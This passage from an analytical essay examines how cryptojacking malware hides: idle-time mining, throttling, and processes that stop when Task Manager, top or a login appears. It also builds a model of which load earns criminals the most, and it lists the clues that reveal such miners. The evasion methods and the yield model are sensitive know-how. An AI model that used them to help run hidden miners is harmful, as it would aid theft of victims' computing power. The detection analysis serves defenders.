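Keeping one thread running while the owner is present adds only half an hour to the 8 hours that the miner gets anyway, or about 6%. That's a small gain for running when discovery is most likely. The single thread would matter more on a PC that is in use for most of the time it is on, because the miner would have little idle time.

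### From custom code to a standard setting

Skynet's operator said he wrote and improved his botnet's code himself, but by 2025 a criminal could add an idle rule by filling in a setting. *CoinMiner* (Gupta, 2025) examines a Windows sample that ran XMRig disguised as Windows Explorer. When it started, the miner received instructions that included the pool's address, the account to pay, how long to wait before idle mining, and how much of the CPU to use after that. The idle level was 90%, while a separate setting limited the number of threads to about 50%. Gupta infers that the miner waited for the user to be idle before using the CPU heavily.

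The names of the two idle settings contain the word "unam". Elastic Security Labs' *Fake Installers to Monero* records the same word in the control panel of SilentCryptoMiner, a ready-made hidden miner that its developer gives away, so Gupta's sample probably came from that toolkit or a related one. Kaspersky's *Undercover miner* describes a 2025 campaign that spread SilentCryptoMiner by forcing YouTubers to promote infected downloads. It counts more than 2,000 victims in Russia and says the real number could be much higher. It lists several of the miner's settings but does not mention an idle rule, so readers can't tell how many of those machines mined only when their owners were away.

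An idle rule is no longer much evidence that an attacker is skilled or patient. Whoever ran Gupta's sample may have chosen the values carefully or just kept the defaults.

### How many idle hours are there?

Mutka (1988), in *Sharing in a Privately Owned Workstation Environment*, writes that most owners needed less computing power than their workstations could provide. Computer scientists in the 1990s commonly estimated that workstations were idle up to three quarters of the time, or about 18 hours a day. Litzkow and Livny, in *Experience With The Condor Distributed Batch System*, distinguish casual users, who seldom need their machine's full capacity, from sporadic users, who need all of it for short periods, and frustrated users, whose work is too much for one workstation. Condor let frustrated users run jobs on the other two groups' machines when those were idle.

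SETI@home gives a rough figure for idle time on computers outside universities. McManus reports that, according to project scientist Dan Werthimer, 500,000 people contributed about 1,000 years of computing time every day, an average of about 17.5 hours per person. This is close to the figure for workstations, but it is probably higher than the idle time of a typical home computer because some volunteers ran the program on several machines, some left their computers on especially for it, and the Unix version also ran while people were using the machine.

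These figures are more than twenty years old and describe desktop machines that people often left running all night. A thief can't count on that today, because many people now use laptops, which normally sleep when someone closes the lid and may be running on battery when nobody is using them. Desktops also sleep if their owners have set them to.

A sleep timer can take away nearly all of the idle time a miner could use, because both the sleep timer and the miner's own timer start at the last input. If a PC goes to sleep after 30 minutes without input and the miner waits 3 minutes, the miner gets at most 27 minutes from each absence, however long the owner is away. In the worked example, the graphics card would mine for less than half an hour during a single 8-hour absence. This limit doesn't apply if the miner's own activity keeps the PC awake.

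Some malware removes this obstacle. Elastic Security Labs found that SilentCryptoMiner turns off sleep and hibernation in Windows, and that another program the same criminals used to install miners does so on both mains and battery power. The miner can then run overnight, but the user may notice that the computer no longer goes to sleep.

Whether a PC stays on overnight matters even more than the choice of idle rule. If someone uses an eight-thread office PC for seven hours a day, with an hour's break for lunch, and shuts it down in the evening, KryptoCibule's rule gives the miner about 1.9 full-speed hours on the CPU, including one from the lunch break. If the PC is left on and awake all night, the miner gets about 17.9 hours. A company that switches its PCs off at night to save electricity would also cut such a miner's work by about nine tenths.

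## What does a miner do when someone looks for it?

Throttles and idle rules make a user less likely to notice a miner. Some miners also hide from a user who has noticed something and is looking for the cause. That user will usually open a monitoring tool, such as Task Manager on Windows, Activity Monitor on a Mac, or top on Linux, which lists the running programs and how much of the processor each one uses. A miner running at full speed would appear at the top of the list, so these miners stop before the user can see them there.

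Pause on inspection usually goes like this:

1. The user notices that the computer is slow or the fan is loud.
2. The user opens a monitoring tool.
3. The malware, which keeps checking whether such a tool is running, finds it and stops the miner.
4. The tool shows a normal reading, and the computer is fast again.
5. The user closes the tool, and mining resumes.

A miner that pauses on inspection stops when someone opens a tool that could reveal it. Unlike an idle-time miner, it can run at full speed while a person works at the computer all day, as long as they never open such a tool.

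The miner therefore loses very little work by pausing. Suppose a PC is on for 84 hours a week and its owner opens Task Manager twice a week, for five minutes each time. The miner loses 10 minutes out of 5,040, or 0.2% of its work. In the earlier example of a desktop that is on for 12 hours a day, the CPU miner lost 29% under KryptoCibule's idle rule. But the computer is still slow and hot for the other 5,030 minutes, and the pause only removes the user's easiest way of finding out why.

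### Miners that stop for Task Manager

Hiding from task managers was already a widely used trick by 2018. 360 Total Security's *CryptoMiner, NvokaBatMiner, Plays Hide-and-Seek with Victims* (2018) describes a miner that came bundled with games from untrusted sources and shut itself down whenever the victim opened Task Manager. The company found it on more than 50,000 computers. In March of that year, according to Google Cloud, a forum advertisement offered a $23 miner that supposedly hid from task managers.

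The best-known example is Norman, which the security company Varonis found in 2019 on a mid-sized company's network. Norman ended its mining process when the user opened Task Manager and started a new one after the user closed it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Discover Stealthy Crypto-Miner “Norman”*.

A Varonis case study describes a company whose computers ran a little slower than usual, with unstable programs and a sluggish network. Its engineers suspected a problem and installed Varonis's software, which flagged computers that were looking up suspicious internet addresses. The investigation found mining malware on nearly every server and workstation. The malicious activity had gone on for months. The discovery didn't rely on Task Manager, and a miner that stops when Task Manager opens doesn't hide the addresses its machine has already looked up.

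The case is poor evidence that the pause kept Norman hidden for those months. Norman was one of many miners on the network, and Varonis singled it out because it made more effort to hide than the others, which had also escaped detection. The Next Web (2019) reported that Norman's mining pool had banned the account it paid into, so Norman may also have been earning nothing by then.

ESET (2019) analyses a mining module that criminals added to Stantinko, a botnet of about half a million computers, mainly in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The module used most of the machine's resources, but paused mining while Task Manager or the more detailed Process Explorer was running. It also paused whenever a laptop was unplugged, which ESET attributes to the risk that a fast-draining battery would make the user suspicious. KryptoCibule could mine at full speed until the battery fell to 30%,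 so Stantinko's operators gave up more mining to avoid draining the battery noticeably.

Stantinko's module kept mining when it found antivirus software. It searched the running programs for 61 names, nearly all of them parts of antivirus products, and recorded any match in a log file, which ESET presumes another part of the botnet collected. Antivirus programs run all the time, so a miner that stopped for them would never work on a protected computer. The pause is useful only against someone who looks occasionally. To evade antivirus software, Stantinko's operators relied on disguising the code and built a different copy for every victim. The module had been in circulation since at least August 2018 and was still active 15 months later, but this disguise may have contributed more to its survival than the pause did.

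### Games and video editing

*CryptoCurrency Miner Plays Hide-and-seek with Popular Games and Tools*, which BleepingComputer published in June 2018, describes a Windows miner that stopped when a popular game or a task manager was running. Players often open Task Manager to find out why a game is stuttering, so stopping during games gave them less reason to look. Windows tried to restart the miner every minute, so mining could resume soon after the game ended.

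A miner loses much more time by stopping for games than by stopping for Task Manager. If a PC is on for 12 hours a day and its owner plays games for 3 of them, the miner loses a quarter of its time. A miner with an idle rule like Skynet's would lose those three hours plus the time the owner spends on email and web pages. The game-avoiding miner kept running during email and browsing, presumably because its developer thought people would tolerate a slow browser more readily than a stuttering game. It stopped only for the games on its list, which was still short. BleepingComputer expected the developer to add others, such as Fortnite.

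A Mac miner from the same period did the reverse and ran while its victims were using demanding software. *Evasive cryptojacking malware targeting macOS found lurking in pirated applications* (Benyo, 2023) traces it to pirated programs such as the video editor Final Cut Pro. The person who uploaded them also offered Photoshop and the music program Logic. In a talk summarised in Jamf's *Mac Malware Mysteries*, Benyo pointed out that these programs all use the processor heavily, so a victim might not think twice about a running fan. According to The Record, the later versions mined only when the victim launched the pirated program.

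The Mac malware also checked for Activity Monitor every three seconds and ended all its own processes if the tool was open, 9to5Mac (2023) reports. It would take a second and a half to react on average, so a victim who watched closely might have seen a high reading just before it fell. The malware then stayed off until the user next launched the pirated program. If someone kept a pirated video editor open all day, one look at Activity Monitor in the morning could stop the mining for the rest of the day, whereas Norman stopped only while Task Manager was open.

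### Servers, where the inspector has to log in

Administrators may leave a server alone for weeks, and they normally have to log in before inspecting it. A miner gets an earlier warning on a server than on a desktop, because the login comes before the administrator opens any tool.

Aqua Security's *perfctl*, published in 2024, describes Linux malware that used this warning. When a new user logged in, perfctl stopped everything that would attract attention and lay dormant until the server was idle again. Otherwise, its miner used up the server's CPU capacity in every attack that Aqua Security observed. If an administrator logs in for half an hour every working day, a miner that stops for each visit loses 2.5 of the week's 168 hours, or about 1.5%.

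The malware had a second defence against administrators who went on to check the processor. It installed its own version of top, which stopped the miner before running the real tool. The reading was therefore accurate, which makes this a different kind of deception from showing false readings.

Neither measure kept perfctl secret. When Aqua Security's researchers caught it on a honeypot, a server they had set up to attract attacks, they found no published analysis of it, but they did find complaints from administrators on more than a dozen forums, in languages from Spanish to Korean. In one thread, *Perfctl uses 100% cpu usage*, anuj9122 posted a screenshot and asked whether the program was malware. The thread is on the forum for Virtualmin, a control panel that administrators use through a web browser. Reading the processor load from a web page might not trigger a rule that looks for logins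 to the operating system, which could explain why the miner was visible. We can't tell from these complaints how well the pause worked overall, because administrators it fooled would have had no reason to post.

Panchan, a botnet that began attacking Linux servers in March 2022, ignored logins. Instead, it searched continuously for the monitoring programs top and htop and ended its miners when it found either, according to *Panchan's Mining Rig* (Kupchik, 2022). Kupchik and his colleagues at the internet company Akamai did not need to see a miner running to find Panchan or the machines it had infected. They first noticed the botnet on Akamai's own network of sensors because of how it spread and the messages its infected machines exchanged. They then worked out how to join that exchange and obtained a list of 209 infected machines, 40 of them active at the time.

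VMRay's *Backdoored configuration script waits until user is inactive (!) to run Linux malware* describes a miner that attackers hid in an altered copy of a script used to build the Apache web server from source code. The malware began mining only after the user had been inactive for at least a minute, and it paused by killing the miner if any of 12 monitoring tools appeared. One of these tools is the system monitor of a graphical Linux desktop, so the attackers seem to have expected some victims to be sitting at the machine. None of the 62 antivirus programs that checked the script detected it. As with Skynet, a victim's failure to find the miner would be weak evidence that the idle rule had hidden it, because other defences were failing as well.

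These cases received attention partly because they were unusual. Akamai's *Cryptominers’ Anatomy* calls the typical miner of 2024 "highly noisy" and finds that it behaves much like those of ten years earlier. Many operators evidently do well enough without having their miners pause when someone looks, even though pausing would reduce their mining very little.

### How the pause gives the miner away

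If a computer has been slow for an hour and recovers within seconds of someone opening Task Manager, the recovery is itself a reason for suspicion. Innocent causes of a slowdown, such as a browser with too many tabs, a virus scan or a system update, normally keep using the processor while Task Manager is open.

The user can repeat the test. Suppose an innocent slowdown has a one in ten chance of stopping just as the user opens the tool. If each occasion is independent, the chance of this happening three times in a row is one in a thousand. Heat is another clue, because the processor takes time to cool. If the fan is loud and the case is hot while the tool shows 3% usage, the processor was busy until a moment ago.

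Leaving the monitor open also keeps the miner off. Kupchik notes that constant monitoring would have stopped Panchan's mining altogether, though this applies only to top and htop, the two tools Panchan looked for. A different monitoring program would have left the miner running and recorded its activity, which would also have helped the owner. A longer list of tools, like the one in VMRay's sample, lets a miner hide from more monitoring programs, but also makes it more likely that one of them is always running and the miner earns nothing.

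Keeping a monitoring tool such as Task Manager open stops the mining and makes the computer faster, but it doesn't remove the infection, and the malware's operators keep some control of the machine. Perfctl gave its operators a way back into the server whether or not it was mining, and Stantinko was used to steal passwords and commit advertising fraud before it started to mine.

The pause also can't change what the miner did before the inspection. Linux keeps a short record of this in the load average, the same count of programs that Condor's idle rule used. As E2E Networks explains in a guide to diagnosing busy servers, the system reports the average over the last 1, 5 and 15 minutes. Older activity fades from these figures gradually. If a miner with *L* threads has been running for a long time and then stops, its contribution to the *T*-minute average after *t* minutes is about

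*L* × e^(−*t*/*T*).

The table shows what an administrator would see on an otherwise idle server if an eight-thread miner stopped at the moment of login.

| Time since login | 1-minute average | 5-minute average | 15-minute average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.9 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 minutes | 0.1 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 15 minutes | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| 30 minutes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

A minute after logging in, the administrator sees a 15-minute load average of 7.5, although the listed programs are doing almost nothing. The standard version of top prints the load averages on its first line, above the list from which the miner has just disappeared. They don't identify the program responsible, and a scheduled backup that had just finished could leave similar figures. But this miner stops whenever somebody logs in, which a backup wouldn't do.

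An hour after the miner stops, the load average no longer reflects its activity, so a lasting record has to come from software that saves measurements regularly. One of the 12 tools that VMRay's sample looked for is sar, which administrators mostly use to display measurements that a separate program saved earlier. Killing the miner when sar opens does not change those saved measurements.

Recording processor use at regular intervals can still mislead an administrator if the miner stops when the recording tool runs. In *High CPU Utilization on GCP Linux Instance Resolved by SSH Access*, a customer of Google's cloud service describes a rented server whose processor use had jumped to 100% and stayed there. It fell to normal as soon as the customer logged in and rose again after they logged out. They wrote scripts to record processor use at intervals with top and htop, but the scripts didn't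 reveal the cause. If the server had a miner that stopped whenever those tools ran, the scripts would have stopped it each time they took a measurement.

Nobody in that discussion identified any malware, so the cause may have been something else. But to notice the pattern, the customer must have been able to see the server's load while logged out, most likely on the graphs that cloud companies provide. The company that runs the physical machine can measure a rented server's processor use without logging in to it or running anything on it. A miner that pauses during logins appears on the graph as a flat line at 100% with a gap at each login, and the times of the gaps can be checked against the server's own list of logins.

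## When does running slower earn more?

A miner that pauses when the user opens Task Manager twice a week loses 0.2% of its work. Running at a permanently reduced speed or only when the machine is idle loses much more, so the miner has to stay on the machine much longer to make up for it. A machine's yield is the total work the miner does there before someone removes it or it stops earning, measured in days of full-speed mining. Yield is load multiplied by lifetime, so a miner at half load must last twice as long to earn as much as one at full speed.

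Suppose a full-speed miner lasts 20 days on average. A pause that cuts its output by 0.2% breaks even if the miner lasts about an hour longer. In the earlier example, KryptoCibule's idle rule let the CPU miner run for 8.5 of 12 possible hours, so it would have to last 28 days to earn as much as the full-speed miner. A miner throttled to a third of its capacity would have to last 60 days.

None of the studies described so far measured how a miner's lifetime depends on its load, so they don't establish whether throttled miners last that long. A simple model with illustrative numbers can show the conditions under which throttling would earn more.

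### A model of load and discovery

Let *u* be the load, from 0 to 1, and *h* the discovery rate, the chance per day that someone finds and removes the miner. Part of that risk has nothing to do with how hard the miner works: an antivirus update may recognise the file, or the owner may reinstall Windows. Call this part *a*. The other part comes from heat, noise and slow programs. It grows with the load and reaches *b* at full speed, and an exponent *n* sets how steeply it grows:

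*h* = *a* + *b* × *u*ⁿ

If the rate stays the same from day to day, the miner lasts 1/*h* days on average, and its expected yield is

*u* / (*a* + *b* × *u*ⁿ).

When *n* is 1, halving the load halves the load-related risk but leaves *a* unchanged. The miner therefore lasts less than twice as long, which doesn't make up for earning half as much per day. When *n* is less than 1, slowing down reduces the risk even less. In both cases, full speed gives the highest yield.

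When *n* is greater than 1, the load-related risk falls faster than the load, and slowing down can pay. A higher load raises the yield only as long as *a* is greater than (*n* − 1) × *b* × *u*ⁿ. The yield peaks where the two are equal, which gives a best load of

*u* = (*a* / ((*n* − 1) × *b*))^(1/*n*).

If this comes out above 1, the best the miner can do is run at full speed.

The next table uses *a* = 0.005 and *b* = 0.045 per day, with *n* = 2. The formula then gives a best load of one third.

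| Load | Discovery rate per day | Average lifetime | Yield in full-speed days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 183 days | 18.3 |
| 20% | 0.7% | 147 days | 29.4 |
| 33% | 1.0% | 100 days | 33.3 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 62 days | 30.8 |
| 75% | 3.0% | 33 days | 24.7 |
| 100% | 5.0% | 20 days | 20.0 |

A miner running at a third of full speed lasts five times as long as one at full speed and does two thirds more work in total. The operator doesn't need to find the exact best load, since anything from 20% to 50% gives at least 88% of the maximum work. But a miner can run too slowly. At 10%, it lasts longer than any other in the table but does less work than one at full speed.

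At the best load, the load-related risk equals *a* / (*n* − 1). When *n* = 2, this equals the background risk *a*, so half of all discoveries happen because of the load. An operator who never loses a machine because of its load could therefore earn more by throttling less.

The background risk, *a*, matters as much as the exponent. With *n* = 2, throttling earns more than full speed only if *a* is smaller than *b*. If the operator would lose the average machine within 22 days even with the miner idle, full speed is best.

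NSFOCUS's *Botnet Trend Report-12* claims that miners hide well by keeping their CPU use between 30% and 40%. The model's result of one third falls in this range by coincidence, because other values of *a* and *b* would have given a different result.

### How fast does suspicion grow?

The exponent *n* depends on who is watching and how the miner limits itself. For someone listening to the fan, *n* is large, because room noise covers the fan at low load but not once the chip gets hot.

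The processor use shown by a monitoring tool can also rise steeply with mining speed. On the two-core laptop chip that Musch and colleagues tested, one mining thread appeared as 25% use but did 59% of the possible work. If the risk of discovery were proportional to the displayed figure, *n* would be about 2.7 for that chip.

Battery drain on a laptop gives the opposite result. In tests by Saad and colleagues on a Windows laptop, cutting the hash rate by a third reduced the extra battery drain by only an eighth, which gives an *n* of about 0.3. Cutting it by three quarters gives about 0.7. Throttling would therefore lose money if the owner looks for mining by watching the battery. A company that watches for connections to mining pools can find a miner at any speed, so its vigilance should be counted in *a*.

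An idle rule fits the formula less neatly, because it changes when the miner works as well as how much. The miner makes its heat and noise while nobody is there, which in effect lowers *b*. Suppose a rule keeps two thirds of the work, as KryptoCibule's did for the graphics card in the earlier example. With the numbers in the table, it would match the best throttle if it removed two thirds of the load-related risk. If it removed nine tenths, it would yield about 70 full-speed days, twice as many as the best throttle. This favors idle-time mining on personal computers, provided the machines stay on while their owners are away.

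### Deadlines

The slow miner in the table does most of its work after the fast one has gone. That is no use if something stops both of them first. If a machine stops earning after *T* days whatever the load, the average time it mines falls from 1/*h* to (1 − e^(−*hT*))/*h* days, and the yield becomes

*u* × (1 − e^(−*hT*)) / *h*.

The next table keeps the same *a*, *b* and *n* and adds a deadline.

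| Deadline | Yield at full speed | Yield at one-third speed | Best constant load and its yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10.1 | 4.4 | 100%: 10.1 |
| 30 days | 15.5 | 8.6 | 98%: 15.5 |
| 60 days | 19.0 | 15.0 | 71%: 20.8 |
| 90 days | 19.8 | 19.8 | 59%: 24.1 |
| 180 days | 20.0 | 27.8 | 45%: 29.4 |
| 365 days | 20.0 | 32.5 | 36%: 32.6 |
| None | 20.0 | 33.3 | 33%: 33.3 |

Running at full speed earns more than running at one-third speed if the deadline is less than about 90 days away. An operator who knew the date could often earn more than either by choosing a speed in between, and full speed is the best choice only if the deadline is less than about 29 days away.

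Monero's developers set deadlines of this kind, though not to target criminals, when they changed the hash function on 6 April 2018, 18 October 2018 and 9 March 2019. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil point out that after each change, a miner that had not been updated kept the victim's processor just as busy, but its guesses were worthless.

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil grouped mining programs that shared payment addresses or infrastructure into campaigns and traced payments to 2,235 that mined Monero. Of these, 27.6% were active after the April change, 10.7% after the October change and 3.5% after the March change. They conclude that most campaigns stopped because of the changes. The figures don't fully support this, because they are shares of all campaigns, including those that had already ended for other reasons. The last count also came only weeks after the March change, when some operators may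 still have been updating their miners. But about 61% of the campaigns that outlasted the April change did not outlast the October one, and about two thirds of the rest were gone after March, which is hard to explain by ordinary discovery alone.

The changes were 195 and 142 days apart. A machine infected just after the April change could mine for more than six months, long enough for one-third speed to earn more than full speed in the model. A machine infected in mid-August had only two months, and full speed would have earned more. An operator with many machines should therefore have mined faster as the next change approached.

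Operators who could update their miners had no such deadline. One campaign, whose miners had connected to a pool from more than 13,000 internet addresses, kept earning after the October change. Other operators had paid a botnet's owner to install their miners, through what is called a pay-per-install service, and had to pay again to install the new version.

### Shrinking rewards

A falling reward also favours running fast, because a slow miner does more of its work after the reward has dropped. *Botcoin* (Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2014) studies ten botnets that mined Bitcoin while specialised chips were making ordinary processors uncompetitive. It shows that the daily income from one CPU fell from 20 cents to 0.2 cents.

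*Using Crypto-currencies to Measure Financial Activities and Uncover Potential Identities of Actors* (Huang, 2017), a dissertation that reprints the study, gives dates for part of that fall. A low-end PC could earn more than 1 cent a day until the first quarter of 2013, but only about 0.3 cents a day at the end of that November. Income therefore fell by about half a percent a day or more over those eight months.

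In the model, a reward that shrinks by a fixed percentage each day has the same effect as adding that percentage to *a*. A decline of half a percent a day would double *a* from 0.005 to 0.01 and raise the best load from 33% to 47%. A rising coin price has the opposite effect and lowers the best load.

### Machines that earn money in other ways

Many hijacked computers also send spam, leak passwords or attack websites. When a noisy miner leads the owner to clean such a machine, the operator loses that income too. If the other income is *s* times what full-speed mining would bring in, the yield becomes

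(*u* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* × *u*ⁿ).

With the numbers used so far and *s* = 1, the best load drops from 33% to about 5%. With other income, running slower can earn more even when *n* is 1. Mining at any speed then loses money once the other income exceeds *a*/*b* (here one ninth) of what full-speed mining would earn.

McAfee (2014) argues against adding miners to botnets at all, because mining makes victims more likely to notice the infection, and throttling the miner to keep it hidden cuts the return. In its example, 10,000 hijacked phones earn $11,000 without mining. With mining, they earn $7.61 more if the operator loses 0.25% of the phones as a result, and $3,265 less if the operator loses 30%. Both results imply that the phones would mine only about $35 worth of coins, so mining loses money if it causes the operator to lose more than about 0.3% of the phones. McAfee calls 30% realistic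 but gives no measurements to support it.

Huang reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about PCs. Mining uses processor time that spamming and click fraud leave unused, so it should cost an existing botnet little beyond some software and management, and large botnets should keep making at least a small profit from it. McAfee and Huang differ mainly over *b*, the number of machines that mining itself exposes, and neither measured it. McAfee's phone example is also a poor guide to PCs, because phones mine slowly and a drained battery is easy to notice.

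### What the machines earned

Published figures allow rough estimates of what four botnets earned per machine. All of them mined Bitcoin.

| Operation | Mining income | Machines | Income per machine per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skynet, 2012 | $40 a day | 12,000–15,000 | 0.3 cents |
| BMControl, May 2012 to May 2013 | $46,301 | 16,000 | 0.8 cents |
| ESEA, April 2013 | $3,602 | 14,000 | 1.4–1.8 cents |
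| Fareit, April to November 2013 | $30,448 | 12,500 | 1.1 cents |

Skynet's $40 is its operator's own claim, and the number of machines is Rapid7's estimate. The operator said his total profit was sometimes $400 a day and sometimes nothing. He also sold stolen passwords and other information, so if victims noticed the miner and removed the malware, he would lose more than the coins. Mining only on idle machines and capping the graphics cards are consistent with protecting that other income, though he gave a different reason for them.

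The figures for BMControl and Fareit come from Huang and his colleagues, who could follow Bitcoin payments in the public ledger but had to infer the number of machines. For BMControl, they used a counter on a web page from which the malware fetched its instructions. The count dates from August 2013, after the botnet had switched from Bitcoin to another currency, so it may not reflect the botnet's size when it was mining Bitcoin.

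According to GameSpot's *E-Sports Entertainment agrees on settlement with the state of New Jersey*, ESEA's co-owner first said the mining had earned $280, then corrected this to $3,602.21 over two weeks. That is 1.8 cents per machine per day, or 1.4 cents if the mining lasted from 12 to 30 April, as the New Jersey Attorney General's complaint alleges.

ESEA's machines earned about five times as much as Skynet's, but this may not be because of its idle rule. ESEA's subscribers were gamers with powerful graphics cards, and the price of Bitcoin had been soaring. The rule didn't prevent complaints. Soltani mentions numerous customer reports of unusually high CPU use, and GameSpot reports that a subscriber found the miner by examining ESEA's program.

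ESEA is an extreme case of an operator that already earned money from the machines in other ways. At $6.95 a month, a subscriber paid the company about 23 cents a day, more than ten times what mining brought in. Even a small chance of driving customers away made mining a bad bargain at any speed. ESEA also had to pay $325,000, about 90 times the mining proceeds.

The closest available figures for Monero earnings per machine come from two banned accounts that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported to a mining pool. One had collected 362.6 XMR (units of Monero) from 5,352 internet addresses, and the other 1,283.7 XMR from 8,099. They averaged 0.07 and 0.16 XMR per address, or roughly $4 and $9 at $54 per XMR, the average price the study uses when it lacks payment dates. A home computer's address can change and many office machines may share one, so earnings per address only approximate earnings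 per machine. Calculating daily earnings would also require knowing how long each machine mined.

### Did restrained miners earn more?

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil had the best data for answering this. They examined 1.2 million mining programs and estimated that Monero campaigns had collected 741,000 XMR, worth about $58 million when the pools paid it out. The ten largest campaigns took 60% of the total, and one of them took 22% of the total. In their table, 2,013 of the 2,235 campaigns (90%) earned less than 100 XMR, about $5,400 at the average price, although their text gives the share as 99%.

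The campaigns that lasted longest were also among the highest earners. Of the 15 that mined more than 10,000 XMR, eight had been active for four years, whereas 70% of those that mined less than 100 XMR had lasted less than a year. This is partly because a longer campaign has more time to mine. Campaigns that started in 2014 also mined when Monero was new and had few other miners. And a campaign can continue for years after losing its original machines if the operator keeps infecting new ones.

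The $13 service that built customised miners let criminals choose to mine on idle machines and to pause while Task Manager was running. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil did not test whether miners with these features earned more. They compared earnings with three other stealth techniques: disguising the program's code, hiding the pool's address behind another name, and routing the miners through an intermediary server. Four of the 15 richest campaigns hid the pool's address and three used an intermediary, much higher shares than among the poorest. None of the 15 routinely disguised its code. These techniques hide miners from pools, network filters and antivirus programs, so the figures don't show whether a miner stays on a machine longer if it keeps the fan quieter.

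The researchers recorded the number of threads each program used, where they could extract it. Comparing those numbers with earnings would also require knowing how many threads each victim's processor could run, because four threads are a light load on a 16-thread processor but a full load on a small laptop.

Pool records also don't show how much of a machine's capacity the miner used. Huang estimates that BMControl's machines averaged 3.75 million guesses per second, close to the 4 million that a low-end PC could make at full speed. The botnet may have consisted of old PCs running at full speed, or of newer ones, capable of 20 million, running at about a fifth of theirs. To measure how load affects a miner's lifetime, a researcher would need the speed, capacity and removal date for many machines. An antivirus company with software on the victims' computers could collect all three, but only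 for the miners it eventually detects.

### Why many miners run at full speed

Huang quotes prices of $5 to $10 per thousand for hijacked PCs in Asia, or at most 1 cent each. A machine that earns 0.3 cents a day recovers its price in two to three days. He knows of no reliable estimates of how long a machine stays infected, but guesses from spikes in the botnets' income that the median is about a week. If that is right, even short infections were profitable.

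Cheap replacements change what the operator should maximise. The yield per machine matters most to someone who has a fixed supply of victims and can't get more. Someone who can replace every lost machine but can only run a certain number at once should maximise the daily income from each place in the botnet, after paying for replacements. If full-speed mining earns *v* a day and a new machine costs *c*, that income is

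*v* × *u* − *c* × *h*.

With *v* = 0.3 cents, *c* = 1 cent and the discovery rates from the first table, each place in the botnet earns 0.25 cents a day at full speed and 0.09 cents at one-third speed. The slower miner still has the higher yield per machine, but the full-speed operator makes nearly three times as much a day from a botnet of the same size.

Operators had a reason to limit the number of machines, because mining pools ban accounts with too many connections. Users of the forums that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil studied therefore recommended botnets of fewer than 2,000 machines as a good compromise between hash rate and how long the botnet lasts. An operator who follows that advice and has no intermediary server to hide the connections can earn more only by making each machine work harder.

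Competition from other criminals also favours mining at full speed. The sample that Ullrich analysed shut down some competing miners when it arrived, and an operator who expects a rival to remove their miner gains little by running it slowly to keep the machine for longer. In the model, that risk is part of *a*. The operator also doesn't know *a*, *b* or *n*, whereas the coins from mining at full speed today are certain.

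Running at full speed may be less risky than it seems, because a victim who notices a slow computer often does nothing about it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code AI agent caught a crypto miner* describes an October 2026 case in which a developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a temperature monitor for a Mac. The chip had reached 112 degrees, and the developer did not know that a copy of XMRig was using about 12 processor cores until the agent reported it.

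The miner had probably been set to launch at startup since 29 August, about seven weeks before the article appeared on 19 October. The developer had noticed that the Mac was running badly but had not traced the cause. If the miner ran on 12 cores throughout, a version limited to four would have needed about five months to do the same work. As Tom's Hardware suggests, the heat may well have led to the discovery, since it gave the developer a reason to want a temperature monitor. By then the miner had lasted much longer than the 20 days assumed in the model for full speed.

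## Which observers does restraint fool?

The model of load and discovery combines everyone who might find a miner into a single discovery rate. But these observers measure different things, so a behaviour that deceives one may not deceive another.

| Observer | Throttling | Idle-time mining | Pause on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person at the machine | Helps, depending on what they are doing | Helps most | Helps only when they open a monitoring tool |
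| An alarm set at a fixed load | Works if the miner stays below the limit | Fails if the miner runs at full speed | Fails, because the alarm is always on |
| A meter that adds up use over time | Delays discovery but doesn't increase the total work | No help | Almost no help |
| A detector that recognises the computation | Little help | Little help | Fails if the detector is always on |

### A person at the machine

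In *Measuring and Understanding User Comfort With Resource Borrowing* (2004), Gupta, Lin and Dinda measured how much of a computer's capacity a background program can take before the user objects. They thought projects such as Condor and SETI@home, which waited until the user had gone, were probably too cautious. They paid 33 people, mostly engineering students, $15 each to use a Windows PC with a 2 GHz Pentium 4 processor. The participants typed in Word, copied diagrams in PowerPoint, researched news stories in Internet Explorer and played the shooting game Quake III.

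Each task lasted 16 minutes and consisted of eight two-minute runs in random order. In six runs, a background program took processor time, memory or disk capacity, either gradually or in one sudden step. In the other two, it took nothing. Participants who felt uncomfortable with the computer's performance pressed a key or clicked an icon, and the program immediately stopped taking resources.

A processor level of 1 means the background program would keep the processor fully busy if it ran alone, and a level of 0.35 means it would take 35% of the processor's time. If the user's program could also keep the processor fully busy, the two have to share it, and at level *c* the user's program runs at 1/(1 + *c*) of its normal speed. The disk level works the same way. The table shows the levels at which 5% of participants had complained.

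| Task | Processor level | Speed left for a busy program | Share of memory taken | Disk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 3.06 | 25% | No complaints | 3.28 |
| PowerPoint | 1.00 | 50% | 64% | 3.84 |
| Internet Explorer | 0.61 | 62% | 31% | 2.02 |
| Quake III | 0.18 | 85% | 8% | 0.69 |
| All four tasks | 0.35 | 74% | 33% | 1.11 |

On this single-core PC, an unthrottled miner with one thread would have been at level 1. Fewer than 5% of the people typing would have complained about it, but most of the people playing Quake probably would have, since they complained at an average level of 0.64. The user's activity can therefore matter more than the throttle. The Windows miner that stopped for games but kept running during email fits this pattern.

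The 5% levels for the browser and the game are probably too low, because participants also complained in 22% of the browser runs and about 30% of the game runs in which the background program used no resources. In the game, the rising load took about 17 seconds to reach 0.18. If people complained at the same steady rate as in the runs without load, about 5% would have complained by then anyway.

People tolerated much more borrowing of memory and disk. Almost 80% of the memory runs ended without a complaint, even though the program eventually took nearly all of the memory. Gupta and his colleagues were surprised that people put up with so much disk activity, and suspected that they barely noticed it because the PCs' disks were quiet and the disk lights were dim. A loud laptop fan would make a miner easier to notice.

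Sudden changes bothered people more than gradual ones. In PowerPoint, 96% of participants tolerated a higher processor level when it rose slowly than when it jumped. Experience also made people less tolerant. Self-described expert Quake players complained at a level 0.22 lower than typical players did, which is another reason gamers are risky for malware to target.

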